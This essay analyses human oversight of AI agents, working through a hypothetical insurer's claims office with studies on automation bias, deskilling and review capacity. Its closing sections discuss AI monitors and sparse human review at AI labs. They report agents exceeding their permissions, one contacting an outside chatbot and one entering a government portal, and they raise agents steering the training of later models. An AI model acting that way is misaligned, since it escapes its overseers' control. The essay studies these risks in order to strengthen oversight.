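People can also trust machines too little. Beck and colleagues cite research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than people overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Together, the studies suggest that people catch more errors when they know the work well and have some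 evidence besides the machine's answer. For example, someone who phones a customer about a refused claim is better placed to catch a mistake than someone who rereads the file the agent used.

### When overrides make decisions worse

People who have other evidence do not always use it well. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose lower-rated applicants over higher-rated ones hired people who left sooner.

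Those managers may have thought they knew something the test had missed. If they were usually right, their choices should have led to better hires. Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good hire, but it matters a lot in jobs that many people leave quickly.

Overrides can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose the claims agents make 1,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. The overseers review all of them, correct 60% of the errors and wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions. They fix 12 of the 20 errors and leave 8, but they also add about 29 new ones, so customers receive about 37 wrong decisions instead of 20.

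A short calculation gives the point at which review starts to help. Call the agents' error rate *e*, the share of errors that overseers correct *h*, and the share of correct decisions that they spoil *f*. Review removes *eh* errors per decision and adds (1 − *e*)*f*. It improves accuracy only if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*, which rearranges to *e* > *f* / (*h* + *f*).

In the example, the break-even error rate is 0.03 / (0.60 + 0.03), or about 4.8%. The overseers improve the results if the agents' error rate is above that and make them worse if it is below.

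| Agents' wrong decisions per 1,000 | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|
| 100 | 67 |
| 50 | 49 |
| 20 | 37 |
| 5 | 32 |

The overseers are the same in every row. As the agents improve, there are fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct decisions to spoil. If the agents' error rate is 2%, overseers who correct 60% of errors can spoil no more than about 1.2% of correct decisions if they are to avoid adding more errors than they remove. The limit falls to about 0.3% when the error rate is 0.5%.

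Overseers may also become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

On the other hand, people may overrule a better machine less often and so spoil fewer of its correct decisions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the tool that was 85% accurate less than the one that was 75% accurate. An overseer who never overrules the agents leaves their accuracy unchanged.

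### Reasons for oversight that remain

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in insurance. Suppose the agents' errors are mostly refusals that leave families without a home after a fire, while the overseers' errors mostly delay small payments. If each of the agents' errors does ten times as much harm as an overseer's, the break-even error rate falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. Review would then be worthwhile at an error rate of 2%, even though it increases the number of wrong decisions.

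The insurer can also have people review only the claims where errors are most likely. If 12 of the 20 errors are among 100 unusual claims, overseers who review only those would correct about seven errors and wrongly change about three correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 20 to about 15. This depends on the insurer knowing which claims are likely to go wrong, and it leaves eight errors among the claims nobody reviews.

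Machines that usually work well can suddenly stop doing so, as the faulty scores in Allegheny County show. If a software update raised the agents' error rate from 2% to 30%, the same overseers would reduce 300 errors to about 141. The insurer may accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary days in exchange for this protection, although checking a sample of decisions might give it a similar warning at lower cost.

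Other reasons for human oversight have little to do with accuracy. The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on which decisions are wrong. If an insurer's rule is unfair, agents that apply it consistently will count as accurate, and an overseer who makes an exception for a customer in hospital will count as making an error. A refused customer may also want to put her case to someone who can change the decision and answer for it. A person can help in these cases without having to approve every claim.

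### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act says overseers should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is probably not enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had training in AI and still did worse when given wrong advice. Researchers have had more success with changing the task itself.

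An overseer can make her own decision before she sees the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar ways of making people think first on 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists judge X-rays either before or after seeing an AI system's findings. Those who judged first took no longer and agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

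More independence can therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose that judging first helps the claims overseers correct 75% of errors instead of 60%, but also leads them to spoil 4% of correct decisions instead of 3%. With 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, they would miss 5 and introduce about 39 new ones, so customers would receive 44 wrong decisions instead of 37. Judging first makes most sense when the agents make many errors or when a missed error does a lot of harm.

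Seeding the queue with known errors may keep overseers alert for a short time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 50% of hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 9% when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from 11 tasks by six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second half, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could explain some of that improvement.

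Seeding also makes errors more common. If the insurer added 80 fictitious claims with faulty decisions to every 1,000 real ones, about 9% of the claims overseers see would contain an error, instead of 2%. Overseers would have 8% more claims to review, and they might become more suspicious of sound decisions. The insurer would also need to plant some unusual but correct decisions to measure how many of them overseers wrongly change.

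Asking for reasons can make people more careful if it applies to approvals as well as overrides. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Beck and colleagues' results suggest that people disagree less when only disagreement requires extra work. An insurer that requires written reasons for overrides but not for approvals may therefore miss more errors. It could instead ask for a short reason for each override and for a random sample of approvals, though busy overseers may soon start pasting in the same reason each time.

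The machine could also show how uncertain it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a trial in which physicians see how accurate the model usually is, plus a colour for its confidence in each case. Earlier evidence for such displays is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. A confidence signal can also do harm if it shows high confidence in a wrong answer, because it directs attention away from the errors that most need it.

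Explanations seem to help mainly when they make an answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its misleading answers. When an agent refuses a claim, it could show the overseer the exact policy clause next to the photograph it relied on, so that she could compare the two quickly. A long, fluent argument for the refusal would give her more to read without making it easier to tell whether the agent was right.

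## Do the skills needed to take over survive?

People catch more of a machine's mistakes when they know the work well, and they mostly learn the work by doing it. The five overseers in the claims office know insurance because they used to settle claims themselves, a job the agents now do.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of practice, or failing to acquire it because a machine does the work. The overseers could get worse at judging claims, and new recruits could learn to run the agents without learning to judge claims themselves. The insurer could also hire so few recruits that nobody is ready to replace the overseers when they leave. These problems need separate evidence and remedies, since weekly practice may maintain the overseers' skills but doesn't train their replacements.

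### Doctors and pilots who work with automation

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

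Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the detection rate was 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations). In unaided examinations over the following three months, it was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

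The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

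Another result from the study suggests that the patients may have changed. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so with similar patients and equally skilled doctors we would expect a rate well above the earlier 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI. Both explanations could be partly right.

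It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time does not explain the fall, because such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in that period. They suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' attention had slipped, and attention may recover faster than a lost skill.

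The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found none. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

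Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

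Okumura and colleagues (2026) followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish situation is closer to that of the claims office. If the agents fail, the overseers have to take over that day, after months of relying on them. Their judgement might recover later, but that would not help much when the agents fail.

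Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

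Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that attentive supervision may preserve some of the skill, though pilots with weaker skills may also be the ones whose minds wander more. The study did not compare the pilots with their own earlier performance, so it is better evidence of which skills were weak than of how much those skills had declined.

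If claims work is similar, overseers who take over from the agents will remember how to enter a payment and send a letter. They are more likely to struggle to keep the details of a complicated claim in their heads, such as what the customer said at the start, which document is still missing and which exclusion might apply.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

People cannot recover a skill they never learned. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning in a randomised trial with 52 software developers, most of them professionals or freelancers. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked, and the other half had only web search and the instructions.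 Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group scored 17% lower, but they also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI made more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them on their own. An overseer needs debugging skills when an agent's work goes wrong.

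How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns:

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
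| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The last three patterns preserved learning, and two of them involved having AI write code. Asking about concepts took only slightly longer than handing the AI the whole task. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better at learning.

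In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that the trial proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The trial does not prove this, because it measured what people remembered about one library immediately after a session of about an hour, when they had no job that required them to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less human participation, but they did not test agents.

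Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of learners practise in a different style from earlier ones. The change is consistent with AI use, but the paper says its field data do not show that AI caused it.

Learning with AI can also go well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but AI might plausibly help here because a trainee still steers the camera and examines the bowel, and each mark on the screen shows her something she may have overlooked. By contrast, the developers who handed their tasks to AI had much less left to do.

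The same could hold for a trainee at the insurer. She gets feedback on every file if she judges the claim herself before seeing the agent's decision. If she only sees finished decisions, she may learn what a typical approval looks like without learning why it is right.

### What Anthropic's engineers say

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the same coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write code.

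Engineers also said they used to learn by accident. While tracking down a difficult bug, they would read documentation and code that turned out to be irrelevant, and come away understanding the whole system better. Claude now often takes people straight to the problem. A senior engineer said he could judge Claude's answers because he had learned the job the hard way, and that if he were starting out now, he would need to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

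Others were unconcerned. Some said they learned faster because they could test more ideas. One said his skills were definitely declining but "could come back if they ever needed to", and another did not expect coding to return to the way it was.

These are impressions from employees of the company that makes the product. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The interviews show that people close to the technology take the problem seriously, but they don't show how much skill the engineers have lost, because nobody tested it.

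Some senior staff also said junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. One was sad about this, although he thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. As a result, senior staff may know less about which juniors are becoming good enough to take over from them.

### Where the next overseers come from

The old claims office trained future experts as a by-product of its ordinary work. New handlers started with cracked windscreens and lost luggage, and the insurer earned something from their work while they learned. After a few years, some could handle a suspicious fire. Now that the agents settle the simple claims, a trainee does little work that the insurer needs, so training her is almost entirely a cost.

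Suppose it takes six years of handling claims to become a good overseer, one trainee in four succeeds, and an overseer stays for ten years. To keep five overseers, an insurer has to replace one every two years, which means hiring two trainees a year. If it stops hiring in 2026 but keeps its current trainees, it will have enough overseers until 2032, because those trainees will continue to qualify. If it notices the problem then and starts hiring again, the first new overseer will be ready in 2038, by which time three of the five will have left without being replaced.

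The cut saves money in the manager's budget immediately, but the shortage comes years later, when that manager may have moved on. The insurer can also hope to recruit experienced people from its rivals, which works as long as the rivals still train them. Each company that stops training leaves the others to pay for some of the training it needs, and if they all stop, there will eventually be nobody to recruit. Bainbridge's worry about plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators applies here to a whole industry.

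So far, this argument rests mainly on how training works, because it is too early for employers or researchers to see a shortage of experts caused by hiring decisions made in 2025 or 2026. The argument would be weaker if AI considerably shortened training, or if agents improved so much that the insurer needed fewer overseers. An insurer that stops hiring trainees is relying on one of these developments, perhaps without realising it.

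### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without much regret. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most no longer can, because programming languages do it for them. Some of Anthropic's engineers see AI as the next step of this kind. One of them pointed out that the earlier step had a drawback, since most engineers no longer understand memory well.

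Whether a skill can safely disappear depends on whether people still need it to notice or repair the machine's failures. In the claims office, this might look as follows:

| Skill | Needed to notice a failure? | Needed to repair one? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a repair estimate by hand | No, a spreadsheet can check the total | No |
| Writing a refusal letter from scratch | No, a reader can spot a bad letter | Rarely, since templates would do |
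| Telling storm damage from rot in a photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing which documents an unusual claim requires | Yes, because nothing in the file shows what is missing | Yes |

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes a stricter test of whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. That seems too demanding as a general rule. Someone who could not write a long contract may still notice that a clause is missing, and an insurer does not need all five overseers to be able to calculate depreciation on paper. But the test makes sense where people must take over completely when the machine stops, as pilots must.

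To apply the narrower test, an insurer must know how the machine will fail, and it may learn this only after it has lost the relevant skill. One Anthropic engineer was confident that he had lost only less important skills and could still write critical code. He may be right, but given Dissanayake and colleagues' results, the insurer should test its overseers' skills instead of asking them what they can still do. It may also be enough for a few specialists to keep a rare skill, provided the office can reach them in time.

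### How to keep people in practice

The simplest remedy is to have people do the work without AI at regular times, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Some of Anthropic's engineers already do this by choice. *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require it, since busy people will otherwise put it off.

An employer that wants staff to work without AI may have to switch it off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The Polish clinics avoided this problem because the AI turned off automatically.

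But the doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback may work better. An overseer who settles 20 claims by hand each week and then compares her decisions with those of an experienced colleague will at least find out if she is getting worse.

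Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Casner and colleagues' findings suggest that a simulator session should switch off both the autopilot and the automation that does the pilots' thinking, such as the map display. The insurer could build a cheap equivalent from old claims with known outcomes. Overseers would receive the original photographs, policy and letters without the agent's summary, and some files would lack an important document. The exercises would also give the insurer a record of each overseer's performance over time. The idea is reasonable, but the studies of pilots and doctors do not show how well it would preserve an office worker's judgement.

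Aviation regulators have accepted for years that pilots need to keep flying by hand. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow, and warning that constant use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The alert is a recommendation and sets no minimum hours, so airlines and pilots decide how much manual flying to do. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that time at the controls may not be enough, because the pilots had retained their manual flying skills better than their navigation skills.

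None of this helps without trainees. The insurer could keep some junior posts for training and have the trainees settle real claims, even though agents could settle them more cheaply. The trainees could still use AI, for instance by asking it to explain a policy clause before they decide a claim themselves. Under the earlier assumptions, this would take at most a dozen posts at a time, in an office that used to employ several dozen handlers.

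A single insurer may hesitate to pay for this, since a rival can hire away the people it trains. Insurers could share the cost through an industry fund, or a regulator could require each insurer to train a certain number of people. Medicine has a precedent for cost sharing. In the United States, the public health insurance programme Medicare helps pay to train hospital doctors, many of whom later work elsewhere.

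## Can human review keep pace with machine output?

Even a well-trained overseer can correct only the decisions she has time to read. In the claims office she has 18 seconds for each decision, enough to read a short summary. Suppose a proper review takes six minutes, because she has to open the photographs and compare them with the policy and the repair estimate. Each of the five overseers could then review ten decisions an hour. Together they would review 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, and the other 950 would reach customers unread.

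Suppose also that 2% of the agents' decisions are wrong and that a proper review catches 70% of errors. Fifty decisions picked at random contain one error on average, so the overseers catch 0.7 of the hour's 20 errors, or 3.5%. They catch more if they pick decisions that are more likely to be wrong, such as large claims or claims with a missing document.

| How the overseers pick 50 decisions | Errors among the 50 | Errors caught | Errors that reach customers |
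|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| Five times as likely to be wrong as the average decision | 5 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Perfectly, so that all 20 errors are among them | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The share of errors caught is the product of the share of decisions reviewed, the ratio of the error rate in those decisions to the average error rate, and the share of errors a review catches. In the middle row that is 0.05 × 5 × 0.7, or 17.5%. Of the 16.5 errors that get through, 15 are in claims nobody opened and 1.5 are in claims an overseer read and approved. Selecting claims for review also works only for errors that leave some visible sign. If an agent misreads a policy clause and refuses an ordinary claim for an ordinary-sounding reason, nothing marks the file as unusual.

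To catch half of all errors by random review, the insurer would need about 71 overseers, probably more than the number of handlers who used to settle the claims. It can add agents much more easily. With 80 agents and the same five overseers, the share of decisions reviewed falls to 2.5%, and even the better way of picking cases catches less than 9% of errors.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

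Anthropic's paper *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance: by August 2026, the agents that the company's employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. The ratio was 19 to one in the company's research organisations, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in the Financial Express. An employee who only supervised agents would therefore have ten minutes for each hour of agent time, or about three minutes in the research organisations.

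Yet Claude spends around 80% of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. The two figures are consistent if each person has several sessions open and can attend to only one at a time. An employee described the job as ‘an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’, a quotation that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) uses as its title.

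Press accounts of how long it would take to read everything the agents write can seem to conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives about half the work week, which matches the summary by Wilmers and colleagues, but this figure covers only non-technical employees. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's blog post about the study, the figures for separate departments are very different:

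| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer who never slept would still fall behind. The estimates assume 250 words a minute, a normal reading speed but much too fast for checking code or a contract. But much of what an agent writes along the way is probably not worth reading. The figures are best understood as a measure of how much employees have to leave unread.

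Employees have responded by managing their agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". This includes building tools that show what the agents are doing. Some employees have one agent sort the requests from other agents, and others write performance reviews of their agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein puts the share at 29% for the infrastructure group, the highest of any group.

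Sorting the requests matters because agents are poor at conveying urgency. One engineer compared them to a group of children in which the one who wants a juice box opened sounds as worried as the one who is bleeding. Hochstein connects this with an idea from older research on human-machine teams, that a machine needs some model of what its human partner is doing to judge when to interrupt. An overseer who gets 50 requests that all sound equally urgent has to open each one to find out which matter, which leaves her less time for the important ones.

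The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and the increase was 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the overall rise to the company's growth. But the increase among non-managers suggests that coordination now takes up more of the technical work too.

The company is also hiring proportionally fewer juniors, who might become its next reviewers. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey, roughly one in three managers in machine learning said AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did one in five in software engineering. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, and the company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Managers now look for judgement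 and autonomy, which people have usually developed in junior jobs.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved changes to a program) per engineer grew 5.1 times, contracts processed per legal employee 3.1 times and invoices per accounts-payable employee 1.4 times. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters' code output increased sharply after adoption. This comparison is better evidence than a company-wide average, though engineers who adopt a tool early may differ from those who wait.

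None of these figures measures how many mistakes people missed. More commits need not mean better code, and People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* reports the company's own caution that higher output does not prove better business results. The qualitative evidence comes from 17 interviews. Anthropic sells the agents and was preparing to go public when it released the study, although two of the four authors work elsewhere, one at MIT and the other at the software company Atlassian. Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well and feel pressure to use it for everything, so an insurer should expect different numbers. The result most likely to apply elsewhere is that agents can produce text faster than the people responsible for it can read it.

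### Why waiting for a person becomes expensive

An agent that waits 80% of the time makes its human supervisor look like the obvious thing to remove. The reasoning comes from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope. If a part of a process takes a share *p* of the total time, and someone makes that part *s* times faster, then

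overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes of a 100-minute session and spends the other 80 waiting for approval. An agent twice as fast would cut the session to 90 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.11. Even an agent that worked instantly would leave 80 minutes of waiting, for a speed-up of 1.25. Ending the wait would cut the session to 20 minutes, a speed-up of 5. A company in this position would gain far more from letting the agent continue without approval than from buying a faster one.

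The incentive to remove human checks also grows as fewer remain. Suppose a large claim needs an hour of agent work and five human checks that take a day each. Dropping the first check shortens the process from a little over five days to a little over four, or by about a fifth. Dropping the last remaining check shortens it from 25 hours to one, even though that check can be the most valuable because no other check follows it.

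The fivefold figure applies only to the length of a single session. If an employee works on a second session while the first waits, the company is already using her time, so ending the wait would not increase its output fivefold. Hochstein notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent waiting for a reply costs very little, unlike an idle machine tool, which ties up capital.

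The 80% spent waiting presumably also includes time when the employee was not reviewing the work because they were at lunch, asleep or busy with another agent. If this accounted for half of the waiting, better scheduling and clearer requests could cut the 100-minute session by 40 minutes, making it 1.67 times faster, without shortening anyone's review. A company can therefore gain some speed without giving up control, but removing the person gains more and takes less effort.

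### From doing the work to approving it

AI companies may be the first to give in to this pressure, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. "Handoff" here means the gradual transfer of AI research and development to the AI agents that companies run internally. The report finds that this transfer has gone furthest in carrying out the work, less far in reviewing it and least far in making decisions.

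Agents now carry out most of the work. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. When agents work this fast, human review becomes the slowest step, and the companies have begun to automate that too. AI monitors read transcripts of what agents did and flag anything that looks harmful. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees them.

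Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of the transcripts Anthropic monitors. The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or 0.05%. The summary of their report gives a looser figure of less than 0.01%, which also fits OpenAI's disclosures. Those imply that human reviewers see between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions.

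These percentages cover only what dedicated safety reviewers read on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They exclude reading by the employee who started the session, who may have read a good deal of it. The reviewers also do not pick transcripts at random. If 40 transcripts a week contained serious misbehaviour and the filters passed all 40 to the reviewers, 50 reviews would be enough. If 4,000 contained it, the reviewers would miss almost 99% of them even with perfect filters. The value of those 50 reviews therefore depends on how common serious problems are and how well the filters work. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

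People still make the most important decisions, and this is the strongest part of the companies' case. Pistillo and colleagues accept that people set the overall direction of research and that senior staff or safety committees decide whether to take consequential steps, such as releasing a model. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of AI research the company has measured. The companies also published most of the figures in this debate voluntarily. They can fairly argue that it is better for machines to monitor nearly everything and people to read the worst cases than for people to read a small random sample.

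Pistillo and colleagues claim more in their summary than their evidence supports here. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February 2026. From this they infer that high-level decisions such as safety assessments are increasingly passing to agents. But "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result, so an agent can lead many tasks without deciding whether to release anything. Pistillo and colleagues also write that the companies expect the handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, citing an OpenAI post and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. These are forecasts, and the people making them could still decide against a complete handoff.

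The worry about what comes next is still reasonable. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but has not said which. A reviewer who checks how an agent carried out a task at least knows what the task was, but if agents choose the research questions, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could then influence how the company trains and tests later agents.

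### When people find out too late

Even a perfect reviewer cannot prevent harm that happens before the review. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time it takes a monitor to flag the behaviour, a person to look at the flag, and someone to fix the problem. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company took another 2.5 hours to end the run, so most of the delay came after the review had begun.

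If the claims office reacted at the same speed, its agents would make about 2,800 decisions between the start of a fault and someone stopping them. If a bad software update made 30% of those decisions wrong, 840 customers would receive a wrong answer. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. In a week of eight-hour days, the claims agents would make 40,000 decisions.

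A developer can take weeks to learn what its agent has done. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare portal in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it only in August. More reviewers would not have helped unless something had led one of them to the right record.

A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which people who handle 50 a week would need about 100 weeks to clear. Reviewers could work faster in an emergency, as they concede, but probably not a hundred times faster. At 50 a week, even an ordinary week's 100,000 flags would take 38 years. In practice, AI systems dispose of nearly all flags, and an emergency would test whether those systems can pick out the right 50 for people to review.

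### Four ways to ease the bottleneck

If people cannot review everything, an organisation can check a sample, have other AI systems do the checking, save human approval for acts it cannot undo, or slow the agents down.

Random sampling is the cheapest form of review, and it exposes common faults quickly. In the claims office, a software update that made 30% of decisions wrong would put about 15 errors in the first hour's 50 reviews, and the overseers would notice a serious problem within hours. Rare faults take much longer to find. Because each error has only a 3.5% chance of discovery, a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 would reach about 28 customers, over seven weeks of eight-hour days, before an overseer caught a case of it. The insurer can use sampling to measure how well the agents are doing, but most of their errors would remain uncorrected.

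The insurer can combine a random sample with reviews of suspicious claims. If the overseers spent 40 of their 50 reviews on claims that are five times as likely to be wrong and took the other ten at random, they would catch about 2.9 errors an hour, compared with 3.5 if they spent all 50 on suspicious claims. That loss is fairly small, and the random reviews would regularly include claims the selection rule marks as safe, so the overseers could find errors the rule misses.

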